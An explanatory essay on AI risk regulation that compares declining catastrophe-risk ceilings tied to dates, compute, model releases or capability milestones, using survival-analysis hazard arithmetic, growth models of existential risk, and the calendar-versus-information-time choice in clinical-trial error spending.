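# Tying declining AI risk ceilings to dates, compute, model releases or capability levels

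## Declining risk ceilings and the quantities they can follow

A declining risk ceiling is a rule that permits less risk of an AI catastrophe at each stage than at the stage before. The argument for one is that a risk people would accept for a single year grows large if they accept it every year, whereas a ceiling that keeps falling can hold the total over all years below a fixed figure. A government could impose such a ceiling on an industry, or a company could adopt one for itself, but somebody has to decide what makes it fall. It could fall every January, each time developers train a model with ten times more computing power than before, with each model they release, or when AI systems reach a defined level of ability. The choice matters little while AI advances at a steady pace, because all four quantities rise together, but it matters a good deal once progress speeds up or stalls, or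 once a developer has a reason to bend the definition of a stage.

Catastrophe here means an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction or an equally permanent loss. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, which statisticians use to study deaths and machine failures.

### How hazard adds up

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Add the hazard rate up over a period and the result is the *cumulative hazard*, H. To get from H to a probability, imagine the period cut into very short intervals. In each interval the world loses a small fraction of whatever chance of survival it had left, and that fraction equals the hazard rate times the length of the interval. Compounding all these small losses leaves a chance of survival of e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is

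P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to H = 0.12 over a year, which gives a P of about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard only matters if the world got through the months before it. P is close to H when H is small, but it is 63 percent at H = 1 and 95 percent at H = 3.

Cumulative hazard is the convenient unit for a rule that divides a total among stages, because hazards from successive periods add, unlike probabilities. An *allowance* is the share of the total that one year, one release or one stage of capability may use.

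Suppose a rule permits a hazard of 0.01 a year forever, and the real hazard equals that ceiling. The cumulative hazard H reaches 1 after a century and 5 after five centuries, by which time the probability of catastrophe exceeds 99 percent. A lower constant ceiling only delays this. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the general condition that humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe indefinitely only if the total hazard over all future time is finite.

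The total risk stays bounded only if the ceiling falls fast enough. If the ceiling in year n is 0.01/n, it runs 0.01, 0.005, 0.0033 and so on, and the total grows without limit, though very slowly, reaching about 0.05 after a century and 0.075 after a millennium. If the ceiling is 0.01/n² instead, the total never passes 0.0165, which corresponds to a probability of 1.6 percent for all time. In general, a hazard that shrinks in proportion to 1/t^κ has a finite total only if κ is greater than 1. A ceiling that halves every year, the schedule in the next section, falls more than fast enough.

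A risk ceiling can add up to a finite total over all time and still allow a high chance of catastrophe. A ceiling that starts at 1 a year and halves annually adds up to 2, which permits an 86 percent chance of catastrophe. A constant ceiling of 0.0001 a year has an infinite total but permits only a 1 percent chance over a century. A finite total matters to someone who wants a guarantee with no end date, but over any horizon that a regulator plans for, the starting level probably matters more than how the ceiling behaves in the distant future.

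### Four candidates

A ceiling tied to dates drops on fixed days, whatever AI developers have done by then. This suits risk that builds up over time. Whoever sets the dates also implicitly assumes that safety work will have improved enough by each one for developers to meet the lower ceiling.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule can set *milestones* at successive multiples of a given amount of compute and lower the ceiling each time training compute passes one. This assumes that danger grows with the size of the training run. Compute is convenient because developers can plan it before training begins, but better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. A ceiling tied to raw compute can therefore stay the same while systems become more dangerous.

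Indexing a risk ceiling to releases means giving each new model a smaller risk allowance than the last. This assumes that each model adds a separate amount of risk, starting when it is released. The schedule therefore omits models that a company uses only internally. Developers also decide how to divide their progress into releases, so two companies with identical technology could be at different points on the schedule.

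A risk ceiling tied to capability levels falls when AI systems reach specified capabilities, regardless of how they gained them. If danger comes from what systems can do, capability is the closest of the four quantities to the cause. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to choose the tests, decide what score counts as reaching a level, and trust that the developer tried to get the best score out of the model.

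### State hazard and step hazard

These assumptions about where danger comes from rest on a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because the exposure is a year longer. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. Its size does not usually depend on how long the move takes, though it can for particular transitions.

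For AI, *state hazard* is danger that accumulates while systems of a given capability exist or operate. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon poses this kind of danger for as long as people can misuse or steal it. *Step hazard* is danger from each advance to a more capable system. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this transition risk and give the example of building an AI whose effect is unknown but immediate. If such a system is going to escape control, it does so when somebody first switches it on, so another year of operation after a safe start adds little danger.

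Writers on existential risk often class AI as a step risk. The economist Charles Jones takes that view in two models, one of them specifically about AI. In both, each proportional advance in technology carries the same chance of disaster, however quickly it comes. The misuse example suggests that AI is not only a step risk. A single system can create some risk when it arrives and more for as long as it runs.

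### Adding up by capability instead of by time

The usual way to compute cumulative hazard is to add up each day's hazard. If capability only ever rises, one can instead add up the hazard associated with each capability level, which is called a change of variables. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it for the level of technology as a whole, and the algebra is the same for AI capability.

If the level of capability, A, rises at a speed of v per year, passing through a small range dA takes dA/v years. If the state hazard at that level is s(A) per year, the range contributes s(A) × dA/v to the total, so doubling v halves the contribution.

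Step hazard behaves differently. Let q(A) be the danger per unit of advance. During progress at speed v the hazard per year is q(A) × v, because faster progress packs more advances into each year. Multiply by the time the range takes, dA/v, and the speed cancels, which leaves q(A) × dA. Trammell and Aschenbrenner handle the two kinds of hazard in separate models. Adding the results gives

H = ∫ [ s(A)/v(A) + q(A) ] dA

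or, for a ladder of separate levels, the sum over all levels of (state hazard per year × years spent there + step hazard of getting there).

Invented numbers show how much hangs on the mix. Suppose that AI passes through three dangerous levels, after which the danger ends.

| Source of danger | Two years at each level | Six months at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly state hazard (0.04 a year at each level, 0.01 per step) | H = 0.27, P = 24% | H = 0.09, P = 9% |
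| Mostly step hazard (0.005 a year at each level, 0.08 per step) | H = 0.27, P = 24% | H = 0.25, P = 22% |

At the slow pace, the total hazard is the same in both worlds, so someone who knew only the total could not tell which world they were in. Quadrupling the speed removes two thirds of the hazard in the state-dominated world but less than a tenth in the other.

### What faster progress does to the total

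In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude from this algebra that the rate of technological growth that minimizes cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", which many people find backwards. Below that rate, in their model, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off between the two.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the 2024 version, which begins with state hazard alone. If the hazard eventually falls quickly enough for its total over time to be finite, moving faster along the same path of technology lowers that total by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. This holds even when the speed-up raises the hazard in the next few years, since it only brings forward a period that civilization had to go through anyway. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain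 with or without a temporary speed-up. Permanent stagnation is the worst case, because it fixes the hazard rate at some positive value forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world thrown back to 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough replays one of them would end in catastrophe.

In their model, the hazard eventually falls because safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so a planner who weighs the two will eventually spend heavily on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The total hazard over time is finite only if the value of extra consumption drops steeply enough with wealth (formally, if a parameter γ exceeds 1). With γ at 1.5 and a present hazard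 of 0.1 percent a year, a simulation gives a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result has several conditions, and AI policy strains most of them.

The argument requires that the path leads to safety, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model made consumption the source of risk. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, he argued, so growing richer gives no strong reason to expect them to shrink. The 2024 version lets technology raise the hazard directly, and its authors believe that it withstands this criticism, but it still relies on a planner who responds well. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed, but moving faster can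 bring it sooner.

The theorem also requires that everything affecting the hazard accelerate equally, vaccines along with engineered pathogens. It does not cover faster AI with safety research left at its old pace, which is close to what people fear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard starts at 0.01 a year and is proportional to a technology level that grows as (1 + t)^k, multiplied by a safeguard factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² regardless of how fast technology advances. With k = 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 0.02, or about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If technology accelerates to k = 1.5 while the safeguards keep to their calendar, the total reaches 0.18 after a century and keeps growing without limit. This is the most important passage in the paper for a dated risk ceiling, because it shows that safeguards that improve by the calendar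 can be adequate at one speed of progress and wholly inadequate at another.

Step hazard weakens the conclusion further. If each advance carries a fixed amount of danger, speed has no direct effect on the total, and halting before the dangerous advances avoids their danger altogether. Speed may also change the danger of each advance, which the 2024 model represents with an exponent ζ. At ζ = 1 the speed cancels, as it did above; at ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the danger of each advance. One reason to expect a value above 1 for AI is that developers who move quickly have less time to study one system before they build the next. According to a passage from the 2025 version, which the business newsletter 2PM reproduces in *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases step hazard where hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. The safest rate of growth may then be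 finite, but it stays above zero as long as any state hazard exists, since a world that stops growing for ever faces that hazard for ever.

Finally, the policy version of the argument assumes optimal policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the conclusion, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments today spend far less on preventing such catastrophes than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends. The result is also not a case against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in the model comes from adopting strict safety rules sooner.

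### Counting time or counting advances

The two terms in the sum have different implications for how a ceiling should be drafted. State hazard adds up over time. Suppose that a rule caps the hazard rate at each level of capability and lowers the cap only when capability rises. If progress stalls at a level where the cap is 0.01 a year, the cap stays there and the permitted total grows by 0.01 every year without limit. A rule against state hazard therefore has to account for time, either by lowering the cap as the years pass or by giving each level a fixed allowance that a long stay can exhaust.

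With step hazard, each advance uses up part of the risk allowance. A yearly allowance still limits the total risk, provided that people can estimate the hazard and keep to the limit, but it is a poor fit because the number of advances varies from year to year. A single advance could use the whole allowance in a slow year, while ten would have to share it in a fast one. After a few years of stalled progress, the next advance faces a much lower ceiling, whether or not anyone has learned how to make it safer. Counting advances instead of years, whether by compute, releases or capability, removes this dependence on timing.

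Which consideration should weigh more depends on the ratio of state hazard to step hazard, which nobody has measured. The catastrophe has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a hazard function. Economists who model the question assume one and work out what follows. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume a form for the hazard rate of extinction, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner set theirs to match a figure of 0.1 percent a year from a 2007 review of climate economics. Records of smaller AI accidents might give a hint if they showed whether accidents cluster around the arrival of new systems or occur steadily while systems run, though small accidents and an extinction may have different causes.

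## A yearly ceiling that halves, under slow and fast AI progress

The simplest declining ceiling falls on fixed dates. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most 0.10 of cumulative hazard over all time, which corresponds to a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. It permits 0.05 in the first year, 0.025 in the second and 0.0125 in the third, and keeps halving the allowance every January, so the total approaches 0.10 but never exceeds it. These numbers are only an illustration. A 9.5 percent chance is surely too high for a real law, but dividing every hazard figure by a hundred would leave the ratios between them the same.

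Any risk allowance developers don't use lapses at the end of the year. If it carried over, a developer that used none for nine years could use almost the whole 0.10 in the tenth, and the ceiling would no longer decline.

The example also has ten capability milestones, spread over what forecasters call the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. On the slow path, AI passes one milestone a year. The yearly ceilings then allow a total hazard of 0.097 across the first five milestones and about 0.003 across the last five. That division would suit someone who thinks the most capable systems need the tightest limits.

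### When ten milestones arrive in eighteen months

On the fast path, the first five milestones take 15 months and the last five take three. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a takeoff of this shape, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. If the takeoff begins in January of year one, it ends halfway through year two. The last five milestones can then use all of the second year's allowance, 0.025, provided that developers used none of it from January to March. That is about eight times the 0.003 that they share on the slow path. The whole takeoff can use up to 0.075.

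The total, 0.075, is still below the limit of 0.10. The burst problem is that the rule now lets the most capable systems cause eight times as much danger as before, only because developers built them faster. Suppose that reaching each of the last five milestones carries a step hazard of 0.005 at any speed. On the fast path, all five fall in one year and add up to 0.025, which just complies with that year's ceiling. On the slow path, the sixth milestone exceeds its year's ceiling by more than three times, and the tenth by about fifty times. A government that applied the rule faithfully would therefore stop the slow developer at the sixth milestone but let the fast one reach the tenth.

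State hazard makes the comparison less lopsided in one respect, because a fast takeoff spends only three months at the last five levels, while a slow one spends five years. However, the rule allows far more dangerous systems in the fast takeoff. Spread evenly, the slow takeoff's 0.003 over five years is 0.00005 a month, while the fast takeoff's 0.025 over three months is 0.0083 a month, about 165 times as much.

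The takeoff's starting month also affects how much risk the ceiling allows, for no good reason. If the takeoff starts in August of year one, its last three months run from November of year two to January of year three and can draw on both years' allowances, a total of 0.0375. If it starts in October, its last three months all fall in year three and can draw on only 0.0125. A developer could exploit this by delaying a risky training run from December to January, so that part of the danger counted against each year.

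Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last vary too widely to design a ceiling around. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) collects published forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. A takeoff that began in January of year one would finish under the first allowance, 0.05, if it lasted nine months, and under 0.00625 if it lasted 3.6 years. If it lasted 15.5 years, it would finish in year sixteen, when the allowance is about 0.0000015.

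### When the takeoff starts late

Suppose instead that the fast takeoff begins in January of year eight. That year's allowance is 0.0004, and the next year's, which has to cover the last five milestones, is 0.0002. When the takeoff began in year one, the allowance for those milestones was 0.025, which is 128 times as much. The schedule permits a total of only 0.0008 from year eight onwards, because the other 99 percent of its total allowance lapsed before anybody had built the systems it was meant for.

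A takeoff with a total hazard of 0.01, or about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, would carry 17 times the hazard permitted over the two years. Assessors also probably couldn't show that an unfamiliar AI system carries a hazard of 0.0002 rather than 0.002. In practice, the schedule would be close to a ban. A legislature that wants a ban should pass one deliberately, rather than end up with one because its forecast was wrong by seven years.

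Forecasts of AI progress are quite likely to be off by several years. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from a forecasting group, the team's median dates for the full automation of software engineering run from 2027 to 2030. If the ceiling halves every year, that three-year spread changes it by a factor of eight. The forecasts also change. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, a difference of three to five halvings. Three months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his own median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives another date, for a somewhat different event.

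A ceiling that halves every year requires safety research that halves the hazard of a given system at least once a year, so giving researchers eight years to work does not by itself make a strict ceiling in year eight fair. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which halves the hazard every eight months. If research is half as productive, halving takes 16 months and the ceiling falls faster than the hazard. Gan derived the 8.3 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgments about a hypothetical takeoff, not from any measurement. The figure also assumes that what researchers learn from weak systems still protects people from strong ones. Slow progress makes this assumption more important, because researchers would spend the eight years studying weak systems.

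A floor under the schedule would help only a little. If the allowance never dropped below 0.001 a year, the allowance for the last five milestones in year nine would be five times as large, but still far too small for a takeoff with a hazard of 0.01. A floor of 0.005 a year would come closer, but it would add 0.10 to the total allowance every 20 years, indefinitely.

### Would the ceiling slow the takeoff?

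One reply to the burst problem is that an enforced ceiling would prevent the fast path. Developers who approached the limit would have to slow down, so the last five milestones would take longer than three months.

This is right if regulators measure hazard continuously and can make developers stop. Suppose they divide each year's allowance evenly over its months, which gives 0.0021 a month in year two and 0.0010 in year three. Suppose also that the step hazard stays at 0.005 for each of the last five milestones, with no gain from further safety research. From April to December of year two, developers can use 0.01875, enough for three milestones and most of a fourth. The remaining 0.00625 uses up the allowance for the first six months of year three. The last five milestones therefore take 15 months instead of three, and the takeoff lasts 30 months.

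After March of year two, however, this schedule permits only 0.044 more hazard in total. If the last five milestones together carried a hazard of 0.05, developers could not reach the tenth at any pace unless someone found a way to make the remaining steps safer.

Gan's simulations include a more realistic version, in which the ceiling on monthly hazard stays constant. When the AI developer reaches the ceiling, it slows down just enough to comply and moves the freed computing power into safety research. At full speed, the hazard would pass the ceiling in month 13. Under the rule, the 18-month takeoff takes about 30 months. Gan chose the level of the ceiling to produce a one-year delay, so we learn little from the 30-month figure. The more informative result is that the same ceiling causes a much longer delay when safety research is less productive. The delay is 25 months if research is half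 as productive as he assumes, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. An enforced ceiling does slow a fast takeoff, but nobody can predict by how much.

A developer that stops training new models can still break the rule, because its existing systems keep producing state hazard, and the current system's state hazard may exceed the ceiling on its own. With a dated ceiling, this can happen without the developer doing anything. For example, a system with a state hazard of 0.03 a year complies in year one and breaks the limit the following January. The developer then has to make the system safer, restrict its use or switch it off, none of which it can do to a stolen copy.

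Companies can at least postpone training when they want to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that his company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (reported in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Six weeks is half the length of the final burst in the example. But Anthropic chose that delay, so it is little evidence of whether a government could impose one on a developer that believed it was about to win.

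The reply fails if regulators add up the hazard only once a year, because the fast takeoff ends in June of year two and they wouldn't count its hazard until December. In most areas of regulation, the prospect of a late fine still deters companies, but an AI catastrophe may leave nobody to collect it. The AI Futures Project argues more generally that evaluating existential risk after the fact is no use when a single failure is irreversible. It proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk for a set period in the future.

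Assessing a whole year in advance is also difficult. In January of year two, when AI has reached the fourth milestone, the assessors would have to judge six more, including systems that do not exist yet and that partly depend on research by other systems that do not exist yet. A shorter period is easier to assess. It also shrinks the burst, because a monthly limit allows 0.00625 in the last three months instead of 0.025. That is about twice the slow path's 0.003, down from about eight times.

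Regulators could also slow progress through the last milestones without estimating hazard. Amodei's proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. If each milestone needed a new model, the waits before the last five would total 10 to 15 months.

### Lowering the ceiling at each milestone

The burst and the late start both come from tying the ceiling to dates, so the natural alternative is to lower it when AI passes a milestone. The two ways to do that give very different results when progress stalls.

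The first is a monthly ceiling that halves at each milestone. If it starts at 0.005 a month and a milestone falls every ten months, the permitted hazard between milestones is 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, for a total of 0.10, as in the yearly schedule. A late takeoff is no longer a problem, because the ceiling stays where it is until AI advances. There is no burst on the fast path either. The permitted hazard over the last five milestones totals only about 0.0002, because the ceiling is low by then and the five milestones span only three months. A developer can increase its total permitted hazard only by advancing more slowly.

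However, the total stays finite only while progress continues. Suppose AI stops improving after the second milestone, with the ceiling at 0.00125 a month. After 80 months, the hazard permitted at this level alone reaches 0.10, the amount that was supposed to last forever. If developers had already used the full 0.075 allowed before the second milestone, the total would pass 0.10 after 20 months.

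Regulation could cause such a stall even if researchers still had ideas. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Such limits have no end date. While researchers work towards the milestone, companies would presumably keep running their existing systems, and a monthly ceiling would keep permitting the same hazard each month.

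A monthly ceiling only loosely limits total risk, even over a few years. Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, and the longest takeoff he allows is 30 months. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling throughout, the chance of catastrophe would be 77.2 percent. In his simulations the risk is usually much lower, because the hazard is below the ceiling most of the time. But in one version, with safety research at a quarter of its assumed productivity, the ceiling raised the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with full speed, because the hazard, though lower, lasted many more months. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly.

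A fixed allowance for each milestone is a budget of that kind. Developers may use 0.05 in total on the way to the first milestone, 0.025 between the first and the second, and so on, however long each stretch takes. The total is at most 0.10 at any pace of AI progress. The allowances for the last five milestones add up to 0.003 whether those milestones take five years or three months, and if a takeoff begins in year eight, the first allowance is still unused. If progress stalls, the allowance does not grow. After the second milestone, for example, systems that produce 0.00125 of hazard a month use up their 0.0125 in ten months, and then someone has to make them much safer or switch them off.

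That last feature gives developers a reason to hurry. State hazard uses up their allowance while they wait at one level, and reaching the next milestone gives them a new allowance. The new one is only half as large, so they gain little if the next system is also more dangerous, but a company facing an order to switch off its main product may hurry anyway.

The tenth milestone's allowance is about 0.0001, so small that the last step of the takeoff meets the same near-ban as the late start. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range, but under a halving schedule the last five of ten milestones get only 3 percent of the total allowance. Most of this mismatch comes from the halving, and a government could choose a gentler decline. If each allowance were a fifth smaller than the one before, with the same total of 0.10, the first would be 0.02 and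 the tenth about 0.0027. The last five would share 0.022, seven times as much as with halving.

The number of milestones matters as much as the rate of decline. If the government split the same takeoff into 20 milestones and still halved the allowance at each, the total risk allowed across the upper half of the range would be about 0.0001 instead of 0.003. Developers would therefore have good reason to argue for fewer milestones and to dispute whether they had reached the next one.

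### Requiring room in both allowances

A government could also set limits by both year and milestone. Developers would count every unit of hazard against two limits, one for the current year and one for the next milestone, and would have to stop when they reached either. The table compares this rule with the others. Its middle columns show the most hazard that developers could incur on the last five milestones.

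| Rule | One milestone a year | Last five in three months | The same, with the takeoff starting in year eight | Total if progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly allowance | 0.0030 | 0.025 | 0.0002 | At most 0.10 |
| Monthly ceiling that halves at each milestone | 0.0036 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | No limit |
| Fixed allowance per milestone | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | At most 0.10 |
| Both allowances | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 | At most 0.10 |

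The double limit removes the burst. In year two the calendar account still holds 0.025, but the milestone accounts let developers use only 0.003 of it during the last five milestones. Developers can use at most about 0.056 over the whole fast takeoff, down from 0.075. The calendar account also prevents them from using most of the total at once, which milestone accounts alone would allow. If AI passed the first four milestones within a year, their accounts would permit 0.094, but the calendar account would limit that year's use to 0.05.

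Applying both limits does not help when the takeoff starts late. In year eight, the first milestone still has its full risk allowance, but the year's allowance is almost zero, and the smaller one applies. A pause in the middle of the takeoff has the same effect. Suppose developers pass three milestones in year one, then wait until year six while safety research catches up. The fourth milestone still allows 0.00625, but year six allows only 0.0016. Waiting has cut their allowance by three quarters, even though a regulator would usually want them to wait. Developers who foresaw this would try to pass the milestone sooner.

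Year one could begin when AI reaches the first milestone instead of on a date fixed by law. This would handle a takeoff that starts late, but not one that pauses halfway, and someone would have to declare that year one had begun. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has automated software engineering, more dangerous milestones may already have passed. The same delay would weaken every later step of the schedule. On the fast path, the last five milestones come about 18 days apart, so a two-month evaluation would leave the ceiling three milestones behind.

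The double limit may also take longer to meet than governments are willing to wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted, China would need about a year to catch up, so Gan allows a takeoff at most 12 months of delay, or 30 months in total. If the last five milestones take three months, the double limit allows an average hazard of 0.001 a month during them. In Gan's scenario, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety research. Reducing that to 0.001 would take about eleven and a half halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the safety research alone would take more than 33 months.

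That scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is at the high end of expert opinion. If the chance is 10 percent and everything else stays the same, the minimum drops to about 23 months. The takeoff might then fit within the deadline, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

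## Clinical trials: spending an error budget by calendar or by data collected

Medical statisticians have worked on a similar choice for decades. A clinical trial has a fixed limit on the total chance of a *false positive*, the conclusion that a treatment works when it doesn't. This limit is commonly 5 percent, written α = 0.05. Statisticians divide it among the trial's stages, and they have to decide whether to define a stage by time or by the amount of data collected.

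### Why repeated looks need a budget

Even if a new treatment does nothing, one group of patients will do better than the other by chance, and the gap between them will fluctuate as results come in. Suppose statisticians test once, at the end, with a threshold that gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. If they instead test at five evenly spaced points with the same threshold and stop at the first success, the risk of a false positive rises to about 14 percent. The risk is less than 25 percent, or five times 5 percent, because successive tests share much of their data.

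Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, note that if statisticians check a useless treatment continuously from the start against a constant threshold, a false positive is certain, however strict the threshold. A constant risk ceiling that lasts forever has much the same defect.

Researchers look at trial results early anyway, because nobody wants to keep patients on the worse treatment longer than necessary. Methods from the 1970s made this safe by using stricter thresholds. With five looks, for example, Stuart Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. The p-value is the chance that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme. But the 1970s methods require the number of looks to be fixed in advance, and monitoring committees often want to change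 it.

### Spending functions

Lan and DeMets solved this with a *spending function*, α(t), which gives the total error a trial may have used by the time it is a fraction t complete. It rises from 0 at the start to 0.05 at the end. At the first look, statisticians set the threshold so that the probability of passing it by luck alone is α(t₁). At the second, they set it so that the probability of passing by luck alone, without having passed at the first, is α(t₂) − α(t₁). By the end of the trial, these probabilities add up to exactly 0.05, because each one counts only trials that have not already stopped.

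Each threshold depends only on past looks and the present one, so a committee can add or skip a look. If it skips one, the unused error stays available for the next.

The table gives the cumulative error for three functions that Lan and DeMets discuss. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first two functions approximate older methods, one by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming and the other by Pocock.

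| Spending function | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t) | 0.00001 | 0.0056 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| Pocock type: 0.05·ln(1 + (e − 1)t) | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.05 |
| Even spending: 0.05t | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.05 |

Halfway through, the Pocock type has spent 62 percent of the budget and the O'Brien-Fleming type only 11 percent. Trials with a single main outcome mostly use the O'Brien-Fleming type, according to *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025). Early data provide little information about a drug's benefits and risks, so statisticians want to stop a trial early only if the effect is very large.

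Only the Pocock type resembles a declining ceiling. Its allowance shrinks from 0.015 in the first fifth of the trial to 0.007 in the last, whereas the O'Brien-Fleming type's allowance grows from almost nothing to 0.022.

### Calendar time and information time

The functions don't specify whether t is *calendar time*, the fraction of the planned duration that has passed, or *information time*, the fraction of the planned data that has arrived. In a survival trial, information time is usually the number of deaths so far divided by the planned total, because the number of deaths determines the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect.

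Suppose a trial is due to run for four years and record 400 deaths, and 320 patients have died by the end of year two. The trial is 50 percent complete by calendar time and 80 percent complete by information time. The O'Brien-Fleming type allows a first look at that point to spend 0.0056 by calendar time but 0.028 by information time. A p-value of 0.01 would stop the trial under information time but let it continue for up to two more years under calendar time. With the Pocock type, the figures are closer, at 0.031 and 0.043.

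Both choices keep the total at 0.05, so spending less at the first look under calendar time leaves more for the last. Under the Pocock-type spending function, the last fifth of the data gets 0.019 instead of 0.007. The ceiling that halves every year has the same problem when AI progress runs ahead of the calendar. In a trial, the shift leaves the error guarantee intact and only makes it harder to stop early and easier to succeed late.

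The difference is usually smaller than in this example. In a guide to its trial-design software, the drug company Merck describes a 30-month trial with an interim look at month 22, when calendar time is 0.733 and information time is 0.796. If the drug works as expected, the chance of stopping at that look is 59 percent when the error budget is spent by calendar time and 64 percent when it is spent by information time. The chance of success by the end is about 90 percent either way.

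Trials usually spend error by information time, which has the advantage of tying the threshold to the strength of the evidence. *Interim analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) calls the information fraction central to the method. But Lan and DeMets (1989) also described a mixed method in which the calendar determines how much error to spend and the number of deaths determines how much data successive tests share. Calendar spending suits trials in which nobody can predict how fast the data will arrive. *A cure model calendar-based design* uses it for a trial that needs about four years of follow-up in any case, and accepts some loss of power if few patients have had the event by then.

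The preferred rule in Merck's guide requires both enough time and enough data. The guide's example is a trial of a drug that takes several months to start working. The trial plans for 340 events in 30 months, with no early looks. If patients fare worse than expected and the benefit starts later, the 340 events occur by month 25, and stopping then would give a 63 percent chance of detecting the benefit. Waiting until month 30 raises that chance to 76 percent. If patients fare better than expected, only 288 events occur by month 30. Waiting for all 340 takes until month 38.5 but raises the chance from 87 to 94.5 percent.

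For trials with early looks at the data, the guide suggests measuring t by the planned or the observed number of events, whichever is smaller. Like the double limit on AI hazard, this prevents fast progress from using up the budget early. Unlike the yearly AI allowance, a trial's unused error budget remains available, so a slow trial does not lose any of it.

Regulators put more weight on choosing in advance. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the body that harmonises drug regulation internationally, calls for companies to specify and justify the number and timing of looks at the data before a trial starts. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) gives the example of a heart failure trial whose planners scheduled looks after one third, one half and two thirds of the expected events. The trial stopped at the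 third look because the drug was clearly better.

### When the total is unknown or changes

Information time is the fraction of a trial's expected data collected so far, so it depends on an estimate of the total, which planners can get badly wrong. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial began in June 1978 to test whether the drug propranolol reduced deaths among people who had recently had a heart attack. It was due to end in June 1982, but its monitoring committee stopped it in October 1981, at the sixth of seven planned reviews of the data, when the test statistic reached 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23.

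The trial was then 83 percent complete by the calendar, but only 318 patients had died, 51 percent of the 628 deaths the planners had expected. Statisticians later revised the expected total to about 400, according to *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), a software manual, which would have made the trial 80 percent complete. Under the O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function, the permitted error at that point would be 0.032 based on the calendar, 0.006 based on the original expected deaths and 0.028 based on the revised number.

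The manual recalculates the thresholds with even spending. At the sixth look, the threshold is 2.38 by calendar time, 2.54 by planned deaths and 2.47 with the mixed method from 1989. The result of 2.82 exceeds all three, so the choice among them would not have changed the decision in this trial.

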